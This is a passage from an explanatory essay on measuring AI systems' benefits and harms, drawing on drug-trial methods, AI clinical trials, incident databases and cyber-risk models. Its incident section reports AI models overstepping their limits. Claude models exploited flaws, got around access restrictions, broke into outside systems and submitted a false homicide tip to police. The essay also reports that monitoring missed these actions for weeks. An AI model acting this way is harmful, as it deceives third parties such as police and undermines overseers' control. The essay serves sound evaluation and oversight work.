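This calculation counts some deaths twice, which Kouroumalis lists among the common mistakes in effects tables. A patient who dies is no longer free of progression, so the first row already includes some of the deaths in the last row. Assessors who commented on early versions of the table also objected that each assessor chooses which effects to include. A scoring formula would not remove that choice. According to a later report by the European Medicines Agency, an international medical council complained in 1998 that no tested formula existed for combining benefits and risks. The agency still relies on judgement.

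Trials of this size can't detect rare harms. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of the 261 patients suffered could still affect 1.1% of future patients. Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug after approval, and the FDA can require the company to run further studies, add a prominent warning to the label or restrict who may prescribe it.

### A good measurement that hid harm

Lenvatinib clearly delayed progression, but the trial didn't establish that patients lived longer. The estimated death rate was 20% lower with the drug (range 43% lower to 12% higher), and many placebo patients had switched to lenvatinib once their cancer progressed. Progression is a surrogate endpoint here, a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, which can bring a good drug to patients years earlier. They mislead when a drug improves the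 measurement without improving the outcome.

The best-known example is a group of heart-rhythm drugs. Extra heartbeats are common after a heart attack, and patients who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as flecainide and encainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. A pilot study of four drugs and a placebo enrolled 500 patients, but Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* notes that it was too small to show any effect on deaths.

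CAST began in 1987, two years after the FDA approved flecainide for a more dangerous rhythm disorder. The researchers checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo, so everyone who took a drug in the trial had already had a good surrogate result. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

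number needed to harm = 1 / (63/755 − 26/743) = 1 / 0.048 ≈ 21

The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes how they went on testing a third drug but stopped that too in 1992 because more patients were dying on it. The drugs sometimes caused fatal rhythm disturbances, and counting extra beats couldn't reveal that. In the pilot study, with about 100 patients per treatment, the expected number of deaths would have been three or four on placebo and eight on a harmful drug, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

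Philosophers of medicine usually cite CAST as a reason to trust trials over plausible mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that Holman instead blames the drug industry's financial interests and thinks the case shows little about mechanisms themselves. On either reading, the number of extra heartbeats was poor evidence of a drug's effect on deaths. Doctors have also applied the trial's result too broadly, according to the 2026 review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. CAST enrolled only people who had recently had a heart attack, but doctors came to avoid flecainide in patients with many other heart conditions.

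Most measurements of AI systems are surrogates, such as a booked mammogram for a scan or a benchmark score for useful work. Whether a surrogate is good depends on what happens to people afterwards, which two large randomised trials have measured.

### Randomised trials of AI

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the standard reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or a reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

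*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial whose main outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The researchers decided in advance that AI support would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the rate with standard screening.

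| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a range from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of the range is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI support passed. But the range includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as fact. The clearest benefit was in staff time. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading, and many Swedish regions have started to use the method.

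Screening with AI support also found 29% more cancers, but this is a surrogate too. Based on the interval cancers (82 and 93) and the shares in the table, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. Only longer follow-up, ideally including deaths from breast cancer, could show how many there were of each.

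MASAI tested a single-purpose program. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose language model, GPT-4o, in 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors, typed their notes as usual. For officers in the AI group, the model checked the notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers rather than individual patients, because an officer who used the tool for some patients would still remember what they had learned when treating the others.

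The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a patient returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having had a missed diagnosis. Six doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

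The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while another contributed 24 without and 329 with. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a number needed to treat of 200, but anything from 13 fewer to one more fits the data. The researchers had planned for a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. If the true fall was only to 1.5%, a trial of this size had about a one in three chance of detecting it.

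The officers' notes did improve. Independent doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group. The tool had no clear effect on patients, but it would have looked successful in an evaluation based only on the notes. It cost only 4 cents per patient, though, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

The trial provides weaker evidence on safety. Agweyu and colleagues call the AI assistance safe in their summary, since reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to it, but they warn in their discussion that the trial was too small to judge rare harms. They estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would have required more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 42 of them as at least somewhat unsafe. The officers were meant to filter out bad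 advice, but the reviewers thought that 716 of the officers' 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports similar results for the tool's use in 2024. Doctors reviewed 1,469 records and found harmful advice in 115, and in 67 of those the advice appeared in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the tool had led the clinician to remove a risk from the notes. The study had no control group, so these counts can't show the tool's net effect on patients.

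Individual stories can't show it either. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a Kenyan clinician named Njeri, who credits the tool with a referral that led to a child's diagnosis and treatment. Without it, she said, the child "would have just gone home". That may well be true even if the average effect is small. A patient who suffered because a clinician followed bad advice would be less likely to know it or to appear in the news.

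Evidence of this quality is still rare. The review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found 11 suitable studies, and only five of them reported patient outcomes.

### Medical devices and planned updates

Regulators usually treat AI software in medicine as a device. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) summarises ISO 14971, an international standard on managing risk that device makers around the world follow. Under the standard, the maker lists what could go wrong, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares them with limits it wrote down in advance. It then adds protections until the remaining risk is within those limits. If the risk is still too high and further protection is not practicable, the maker may ask whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh it.

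This order differs from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose the hospital's limit is 1% of emergencies missed, and the agent misses 4%. Before weighing benefits, the hospital has to extend the list of danger words, have a nurse read the transcripts and try any other practicable protection. If the agent still misses 2%, the hospital can weigh that risk against the benefits to patients, such as shorter waits. The standard defines benefit in terms of health and patient care, so savings alone wouldn't count. But the hospital chooses the 1% limit itself, and carelessly setting it too high would make the whole procedure lenient.

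Software also changes after approval. Under a US law passed in 2022, the FDA can approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each change must pass, and the possible benefits and risks. The maker can release those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a company could plan to retrain a scan-reading program on images from a new type of scanner, and promise to withhold the update if the retrained program missed more tumours than the current version on a fixed set of test scans. The company would need a new application if it wanted the program to read scans of a different organ.

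This works less well for a product built on someone else's general-purpose model. The product's maker may not know what the model's developer will change, or when, so it can't describe the changes in advance. It can plan to test each new version before switching to it, but only if the developer keeps the old version available in the meantime.

### Proposals to approve general-purpose models

Some researchers want regulators to approve general-purpose models before release, as they approve drugs and high-risk devices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, argues that these models are at least as complex as the devices the FDA classes as highest-risk and could do as much harm. A flaw in one model spreads to every product built on it, often before anyone can recall the model, so a regulator should check the model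 as well as the products.

The best argument for making companies show that a model is safe before they sell it is that it gives them a strong reason to produce the evidence. A company that can sell a model until someone proves it harmful gains little by looking for harm. Regulators also learn from each application what to ask for next time, which is largely how the FDA built up its expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute would therefore begin with light requirements and extensive disclosure, and tighten the requirements as tests improve. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* adds that companies have already broken voluntary commitments.

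*Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on aircraft certification but starts oversight earlier, requiring a company to get permission before it begins a very large training run. During training, the company and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one, and the company could release the model only after it passed. Few companies can afford such training runs, so the regulator would have few to oversee, and early oversight would also help protect models from theft. But the paper lists serious obstacles. For instance, a company might use an unapproved model internally, and nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design a reliable experiment for each.

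Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell set out the main objections in a 2024 paper on the pitfalls of an "FDA for AI". Approval requires a defined product, but a model changes whenever someone updates it or gives it new instructions or tools. Approval also requires experiments that reveal the important harms, but we may not know how to describe the worst harms of advanced AI, let alone estimate their probability. Many different parties train, adapt and use a model, so it is unclear who should apply for approval. The risks may also affect people who don't use the product. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, but think regulators should first learn from other kinds of AI rules and from better tests.

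The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group, distinguishes between models and products. FDA methods suit a product with a specific use, because a company can test whether it is safe and effective for that use. For the underlying model, it may be impossible to identify every harm in advance, and rules for systemic risk in finance may be a better guide. Developers would still have to document their models so that others could test the products built on them.

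A more recent alternative is to set limits on risk without weighing the benefits each time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers and governments define severe outcomes they won't accept, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and leave a margin of safety because estimates are uncertain. Such limits don't require a stated use, but someone still has to show that a model's risk is below the limit.

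The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument about incentives holds despite these objections, because it depends on who must supply the evidence, not on the kind of test. But the objections show that a regulator couldn't simply ask for a phase 3 trial of a general-purpose model. The Institute proposes requiring approval for both the model and the product. The regulator would assess the model for harms that cut across many uses and the product for harms specific to its use. The hospital's agent would then need evidence about emergencies, whatever the regulator had decided about the underlying model.

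### How far the method transfers

An AI system may change before its trial results appear, whereas a drug's active molecule is the same in the pharmacy as it was in the trial. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. The trial's final results were published more than three years after the last woman joined. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer models to do better.

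Drug regulators let a company sell a generic copy of a medicine without repeating the original trials if the copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood at about the same speed. No comparable measurement exists for two versions of a language model. Scores on standard tests can't establish that two versions are equivalent, because models tuned to sound warm made more errors while their scores hardly changed.

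Comparing each version only with the previous one is also risky. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that devices approved by comparison with earlier ones have drifted from the use regulators first approved. Quality can drift too. If every update may be 20% worse than the version before it, as MASAI's margin would allow, the fifth update could have about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) the original rate of harm. Developers can prevent this by comparing every version with the original baseline, which for mammograms is two radiologists.

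The lack of a stated use is harder to fix. Agweyu and colleagues had trouble choosing an outcome even within primary care. The tool might help with malaria, diabetes and a child's cough, so measuring its effect on one disease would miss much of its value, while a broad outcome such as treatment failure depends on much besides the clinician's advice. A chatbot for the public has far more uses, and a trial that averaged results across them could miss a serious harm in one use if the others showed small benefits. Companies can run separate trials for a few important uses, but users will find others. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but a trained professional then takes responsibility for the choice.

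Consent doesn't carry over easily either. In Kenya, patients agreed to take part after being told that a tool that used AI would assist the clinician, and each could hope to benefit. Someone defrauded by a person using a chatbot has not consented to the risk and gains nothing from it. A trial that randomly assigned chatbots to users and relied on those users' reports of how they were doing wouldn't record this harm.

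Drug regulators sometimes consider effects on people other than the patient. The FDA considers misuse and accidental exposure when it assesses opioid painkillers, and the spread of disease when it assesses vaccines. AI trials could likewise measure harm to outsiders where researchers can trace it, for example by surveying a company's customers as well as its staff when the company uses an agent. Measuring the harm doesn't make it acceptable to those who bear it. A patient may reasonably accept a 2% risk of death for a better chance against cancer, but this doesn't justify a company accepting a risk on behalf of strangers.

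A trial of individuals can give the wrong answer when some of a system's effects appear only once nearly everyone uses it. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and researchers give half of them an AI tool that improves their letters. The users get 14 jobs and the others get 6, so the tool seems to raise the chance of a job from 12% to 28%. If all 100 applicants use the tool, there are still only 20 jobs, so everyone's chance is 20%, the same as if nobody had it.

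Harms can stay hidden in the same way. Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on automated advice for long enough may lose some of their own skill, which a three-month trial could hardly detect. A trial in 16 clinics also provides no information about the risk of a faulty update that affects most of a country's clinics at once.

Researchers can measure some of these effects by randomising whole groups of people. Vaccine trials sometimes randomise villages, because a vaccine also protects the neighbours of people who receive it. An AI trial could similarly randomise clinics, schools or towns. This requires many more people, and it can't measure effects that spread across all the groups, such as those on a national job market or an election. Researchers then have to compare places that adopted a system early with places that adopted it late. Like the people who answered the HIV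 clinics' messages, early adopters may differ from late ones in ways that have nothing to do with AI.

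## Records of AI systems in use

Most general-purpose AI systems reach the public without a randomised trial. People learn about their effects mainly from three kinds of record. Incident databases collect public reports of harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies on volunteers and draws mostly on news stories. In October 2025 it held 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents. Company reports describe what a developer has found in its own tests and logs. Usage data include figures on requests, users and spending, and the company that collects them usually keeps them internal.

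### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

Only the second is a measure of risk. Suppose an agent has these records (all numbers are invented):

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 40 million |
| Reported incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Reported incidents per million tasks | 5 | 2.5 |

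Reported incidents have doubled, but the reported rate per task has halved. If the database records the same share of incidents each year, the actual risk per task has also halved. But if it records 20% in the first year and 10% in the second, perhaps because such incidents are no longer news, the actual number of incidents rose from 250 to 1,000 and the risk per task stayed at 25 per million.

A hospital needs the rate to decide whether to use the agent, while a regulator needs the total, which has risen in either case, to decide how many investigators to hire.

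### Adjusting for exposure

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct incident counts as health agencies correct counts of disease. They estimated how many recent incidents had yet to be reported, divided the counts by a measure of exposure, and in one of their two case studies used Google searches to adjust for media attention. They then looked for lasting changes using statistical methods, and used a set of rules to place each month in one of six phases, ranging from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

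The first case study covers 75 incidents with automated vehicles between 2014 and early 2025. California requires companies that test such vehicles to report collisions and mileage, so the researchers could calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents hardly changed over those four years, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the whole period. Abraham and colleagues conclude that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, accounts for the incidents. But if the rate had no real trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep 27% of the time, so the fall is only weak evidence that the cars became safer. The database also includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, and the mileage data cover neither.

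The researchers also compared the database with California's mandatory collision reports and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two series. When they applied the phase rules to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database contained no incidents in 46 of those months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. The phases matched in only 13 of the other 39 months. Some disagreement is expected, because newspapers ignore the minor collisions that companies must report. Still, someone using only the database would have learned almost nothing about the trend in collisions.

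Abraham and colleagues therefore want experts to interpret the data. As a demonstration, they use the incident reports to work out when Waymo and Cruise expanded or stopped their services in California. However, they assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so they attribute any increase in incidents to more driving. An expert who reasons this way can detect an increase in driving but will miss a rise in risk per mile.

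The second case study is about deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video that people make with AI. Nobody counts how many deepfakes are made, so the researchers estimated exposure from the number of users who had starred (bookmarked) eight popular tools on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. Across 296 incidents, the series adjusted for exposure rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The result held under many different statistical settings, but these tests can't show whether stars track the number of deepfakes, since many people use commercial apps or never star anything. The six-phase rules classified the final phase as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers judged it "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk.

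Neither case study covers chatbots or agents. For an agent, a useful denominator would be the number of tasks of a given type it attempted with given permissions. An agent that can only read web pages poses different risks from one that can also submit forms, however many tasks each completes.

### The false police tip

Investigators can also examine a single incident closely, as doctors do in a case report about one patient. This can answer some questions that a database of thousands of brief entries can't.

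Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several cases of unintended actions by Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on the web pages they could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

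Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On July 18, the model reached a page that described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. It wrote in the form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

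The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and notified the police on October 7. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives October 7, but Anthropic's own report gives October 8. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine, so faster notification would have shortened the delay only slightly.

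This one case shows that a model can send the police false information about a murder even though nobody asked it to deceive anyone. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content, but a detective who followed up the tip would still have been misled. Two safeguards failed. The instructions did not cover forms, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the submission for ten weeks. A label on the police website, which Anthropic did not control, kept the tip from investigators.

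The case can't establish how often this happens. The known rate could be one in 1,000 or one in ten million, depending on how many tasks of this kind Anthropic ran. People send false tips too, and the case doesn't provide a human rate for comparison. Anthropic built tools that blocked every case in its report, but this is weak evidence that the problem is fixed because the engineers already knew those cases. The tools would have to be tested on new cases to show how well they work on actions that nobody anticipated.

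### Choosing the denominator

Some company reports do include a denominator. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35%. This rate doesn't apply to customers' use, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and it ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models.

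Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a measured incident rate can depend on which transcripts are searched. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, it found transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

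Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but this doesn't mean the models are safer. The first stage of the wider search looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, or 2% of the total. A model can't break into an outside system it can't reach, so the models had little opportunity to do so in the other 98%. A company could therefore make its rate look reassuring by adding harmless transcripts to the denominator.

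### Evidence of benefits

Claims about benefits need the same scrutiny. Programming is one of the easier fields in which to check them, because software companies keep unusually detailed records of what their staff produce.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked staff to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Accepted changes per engineer, the company's own measure, rose 2.31-fold. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

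Not all of this increase was due to AI. To estimate AI's part, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Suppose adopters go from 20 changes a month to 30, while the others go from 20 to 24. The adopters' output rises 1.5-fold and the others' 1.2-fold, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, an increase of 25%.

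Using this approach, the researchers estimate that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. They assume that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Output was fairly flat before most developers adopted AI, which supports the assumption, but developers chose when to start, and some may have changed other habits in the same month. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either figure. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Comparisons also became harder as AI spread, and after the last model release in the study only 36 developers were working without AI.

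A randomised trial would remove the bias that comes from who chooses to adopt AI. He et al. cite trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower. Trials give stronger evidence of cause, but a result from a short task with an older tool may not apply to a company whose staff have used AI for ten months. The company in this study is also a favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools and much new code, so He et al. treat its gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

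The revert rate stayed flat while the company's total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, so the number of reverted changes also roughly tripled. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, and the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. The stable revert rate could therefore mean that the code was as good as before, or that it was worse and a smaller share of it was reviewed.

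To get these gains, the company was spending $856 a month per developer on one AI tool by April 2026, or about $19 per code change. These figures exclude the time of reviewers, who each had twice as many changes to handle.

### From output to value

A code change is only an early step towards a benefit. The company might release a feature, customers might use it, and it might save them time, but the benefit can be lost at any of these steps. Code output is therefore a surrogate endpoint, like the heartbeat counts in the heart-drug trials.

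Suppose a company's programmers write twice as many code changes with AI but publish only 25% more software releases (both figures are invented). They then write 2/1.25 = 1.6 times as many changes per release as before.

The gap could arise because code waits longer for review and testing, because much of the extra code isn't worth releasing, or because each release now contains more. A count of releases can't tell us which of these explanations are right, and if releases do contain more, the count understates the benefit.

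He and colleagues could check only the early steps. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features per developer roughly doubled, so staff were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, perhaps because developers finally had time for old faults, or because AI was creating new ones. They couldn't tell where the bugs came from because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

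The hospital's bookings are the same kind of surrogate. If the agent books 20% more appointments and none of the extra patients turn up, those appointments go unused when other patients could have had them.

### What is missing on both sides

Harms go unrecorded when nobody notices them, when the victim doesn't know that AI was involved, or when the incident isn't newsworthy. Benefits go unrecorded too, because few people report routine successes, such as a chatbot explaining a tenancy agreement correctly. Companies tend to publicise successful projects and quietly drop the others. People who find a tool useless stop using it, so surveys of its users miss them. There is no reason to expect the missing harms and benefits to cancel out.

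Even the extent of AI use can be hard to establish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public code from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of code changes by the end of the study period. This is a minimum, because AI-written code is not always marked. Some of the "human" changes were therefore probably AI-written, which makes comparisons between the two groups less reliable. People other than the author typically reviewed AI changes less often than human ones, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it seems to reflect the habits of a few prolific contributors more than a general neglect of AI code.

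Epidemiologists have a way to estimate what their records miss, called capture-recapture, which needs two independent sources. Suppose the hospital's transcript reviews find 40 wrong bookings, patients' complaints reveal 30, and 12 appear in both. The reviews caught 12 of the 30 errors that patients complained about, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all errors, the total is:

40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The hospital knows of 58 errors (40 + 30 − 12) out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain undiscovered. If both sources tend to find the same obvious errors, the overlap is misleadingly large and the true total is higher than 100.

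Outsiders can rarely make such estimates for general-purpose AI because the necessary data are split between organisations. The developer has the transcripts and knows how many tasks its model attempted, but it usually doesn't know what happened afterwards. The hospital knows whether the patient arrived, but not whether the same model is failing elsewhere. Volunteers who run incident databases have neither kind of data. Only Anthropic could have searched the 481 million transcripts, and it found the fourth break-in only because it was preparing to share material with an outsider. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, welcomed the October disclosures but said they underscored the need for independent verification.

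### A minimum record

A record that supports a release decision needs at least seven items. The table uses invented numbers to show what the hospital might write down for one month.

| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model release, instructions and tools in use | An update can change the risk |
| Task | Booking, moving and cancelling visits | Success at one task is weak evidence about another |
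| Permissions | Can change appointments; can't read medical notes | They limit what an error can do |
| Amount of use | 10,000 calls, 10 of them about emergencies | Each harm needs its own denominator |
| Harm | 2 lost bookings in 500 randomly chosen calls; no known missed emergency | The search method determines what staff find |
| Benefit | 81% of booked patients attended | Bookings alone are only output |
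| Baseline | 78% attended when receptionists booked similar visits | Without it, nobody knows what the agent changed |

Existing records often lack at least one of these. The logs that He and colleagues used did not identify the model behind each developer's work, so the researchers couldn't tell directly which developers had switched to a newer model. The public account of the police tip includes the model, the task and the permissions, but not the number of similar tasks.

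The harm entry should record when the event happened, when someone discovered it and when the affected people learned of it. Abraham and colleagues propose reporting deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. A 15-day limit counted from discovery would not have changed the Philadelphia case, because Anthropic told the police within nine or ten days. With all three dates, a regulator could see that the company needed better detection.

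The hospital could share this table without releasing patient transcripts, and thirty hospitals could combine theirs if they defined a lost booking the same way. A chatbot's developer would find the second row harder to fill in, because users don't state their tasks in a form that anyone can count. The developer could classify a random sample of conversations and publish a separate record for each common use, such as medical questions or tax advice. The sample would contain few examples of rare uses, which may include the most dangerous ones.

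## Expert estimates and cost-benefit models for harms without a record

Some of the worst harms that people fear from AI have never happened, so there is no record of how often they occur. To estimate the risk of such a harm, analysts break a scenario into steps, ask experts how likely each step is and how much damage would follow, and combine the answers. The result is still an opinion, but others can see which assumptions it depends on.

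### From a test score to an estimate of harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs' fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. In one scenario, attackers break into a small company through software that it exposes to the internet, then demand a ransom. The expected harm per year has four factors:

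expected harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack's probability of success depends on a series of steps, such as getting into the network and encrypting the files. Murray and colleagues took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any step fails. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time, 3.1% of attacks succeed. If AI raises each step's success rate to 60%, 7.8% succeed, about two and a half times as many.

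The researchers first used data from police, government agencies and security companies to set a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. They then linked each factor to a test score. They used two tests: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles that they ranked by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They measured an AI system's ability by the hardest task it could solve. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an earlier study of this kind, in which experts estimated how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if they had a model of a given ability.

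Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, each with a range, for one of the nine scenarios in a Delphi study. In this kind of study, experts answer separately, discuss their differences and then answer again. For each expert, a computer repeatedly drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

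Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 50 | 75 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $297 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but multiplying them almost triples the total. The uncertainty multiplies too. If each figure in the last column could be half or double the true value, and the errors are independent, the total could easily be wrong by a factor of four, which gives a range from $74 million to $1.2 billion. If the experts err in the same direction on all four figures, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16. Even the narrower range includes the possibility that AI makes no difference.

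In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk with the best AI systems of the time was above the baseline. The estimates were even higher for an AI system that could solve every task in both tests. But the experts disagreed more as the tasks got harder, so their estimates are least certain for the most capable systems. They also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%.

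Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, because recruiting people for every scenario is slow. The models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but the models often gave lower estimates for quantities, with less uncertainty. Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence, since their answers may all reflect the same training texts.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that experts can find where they disagree, which is useful even when the total risk estimate is unreliable. Two experts may both rate a risk as high, one because she expects more attackers and the other because he expects more damage per attack, and these two problems need different protections.

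This model doesn't give a company enough information to decide on a release. Neither test measures the ability to deceive people, although several scenarios depend on it. The researchers also assumed that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, so the estimates apply to a release whose safeguards don't work. The company would have to repeat the estimate with its safeguards in place to find out how much they reduce the risk.

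### Written scenarios and insurers' estimates

A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those observed, those imagined and those not yet imagined. They want to move events out of the last group faster than experience would. Otherwise, analysts tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, a mistake that the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

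Their method separates imagination from calculation. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. An independent group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates its probability and the damage it would cause, while also taking account of real events. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story and starts again with a new one. In the simplest version of their mathematics, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from a random number of catastrophes:

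total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

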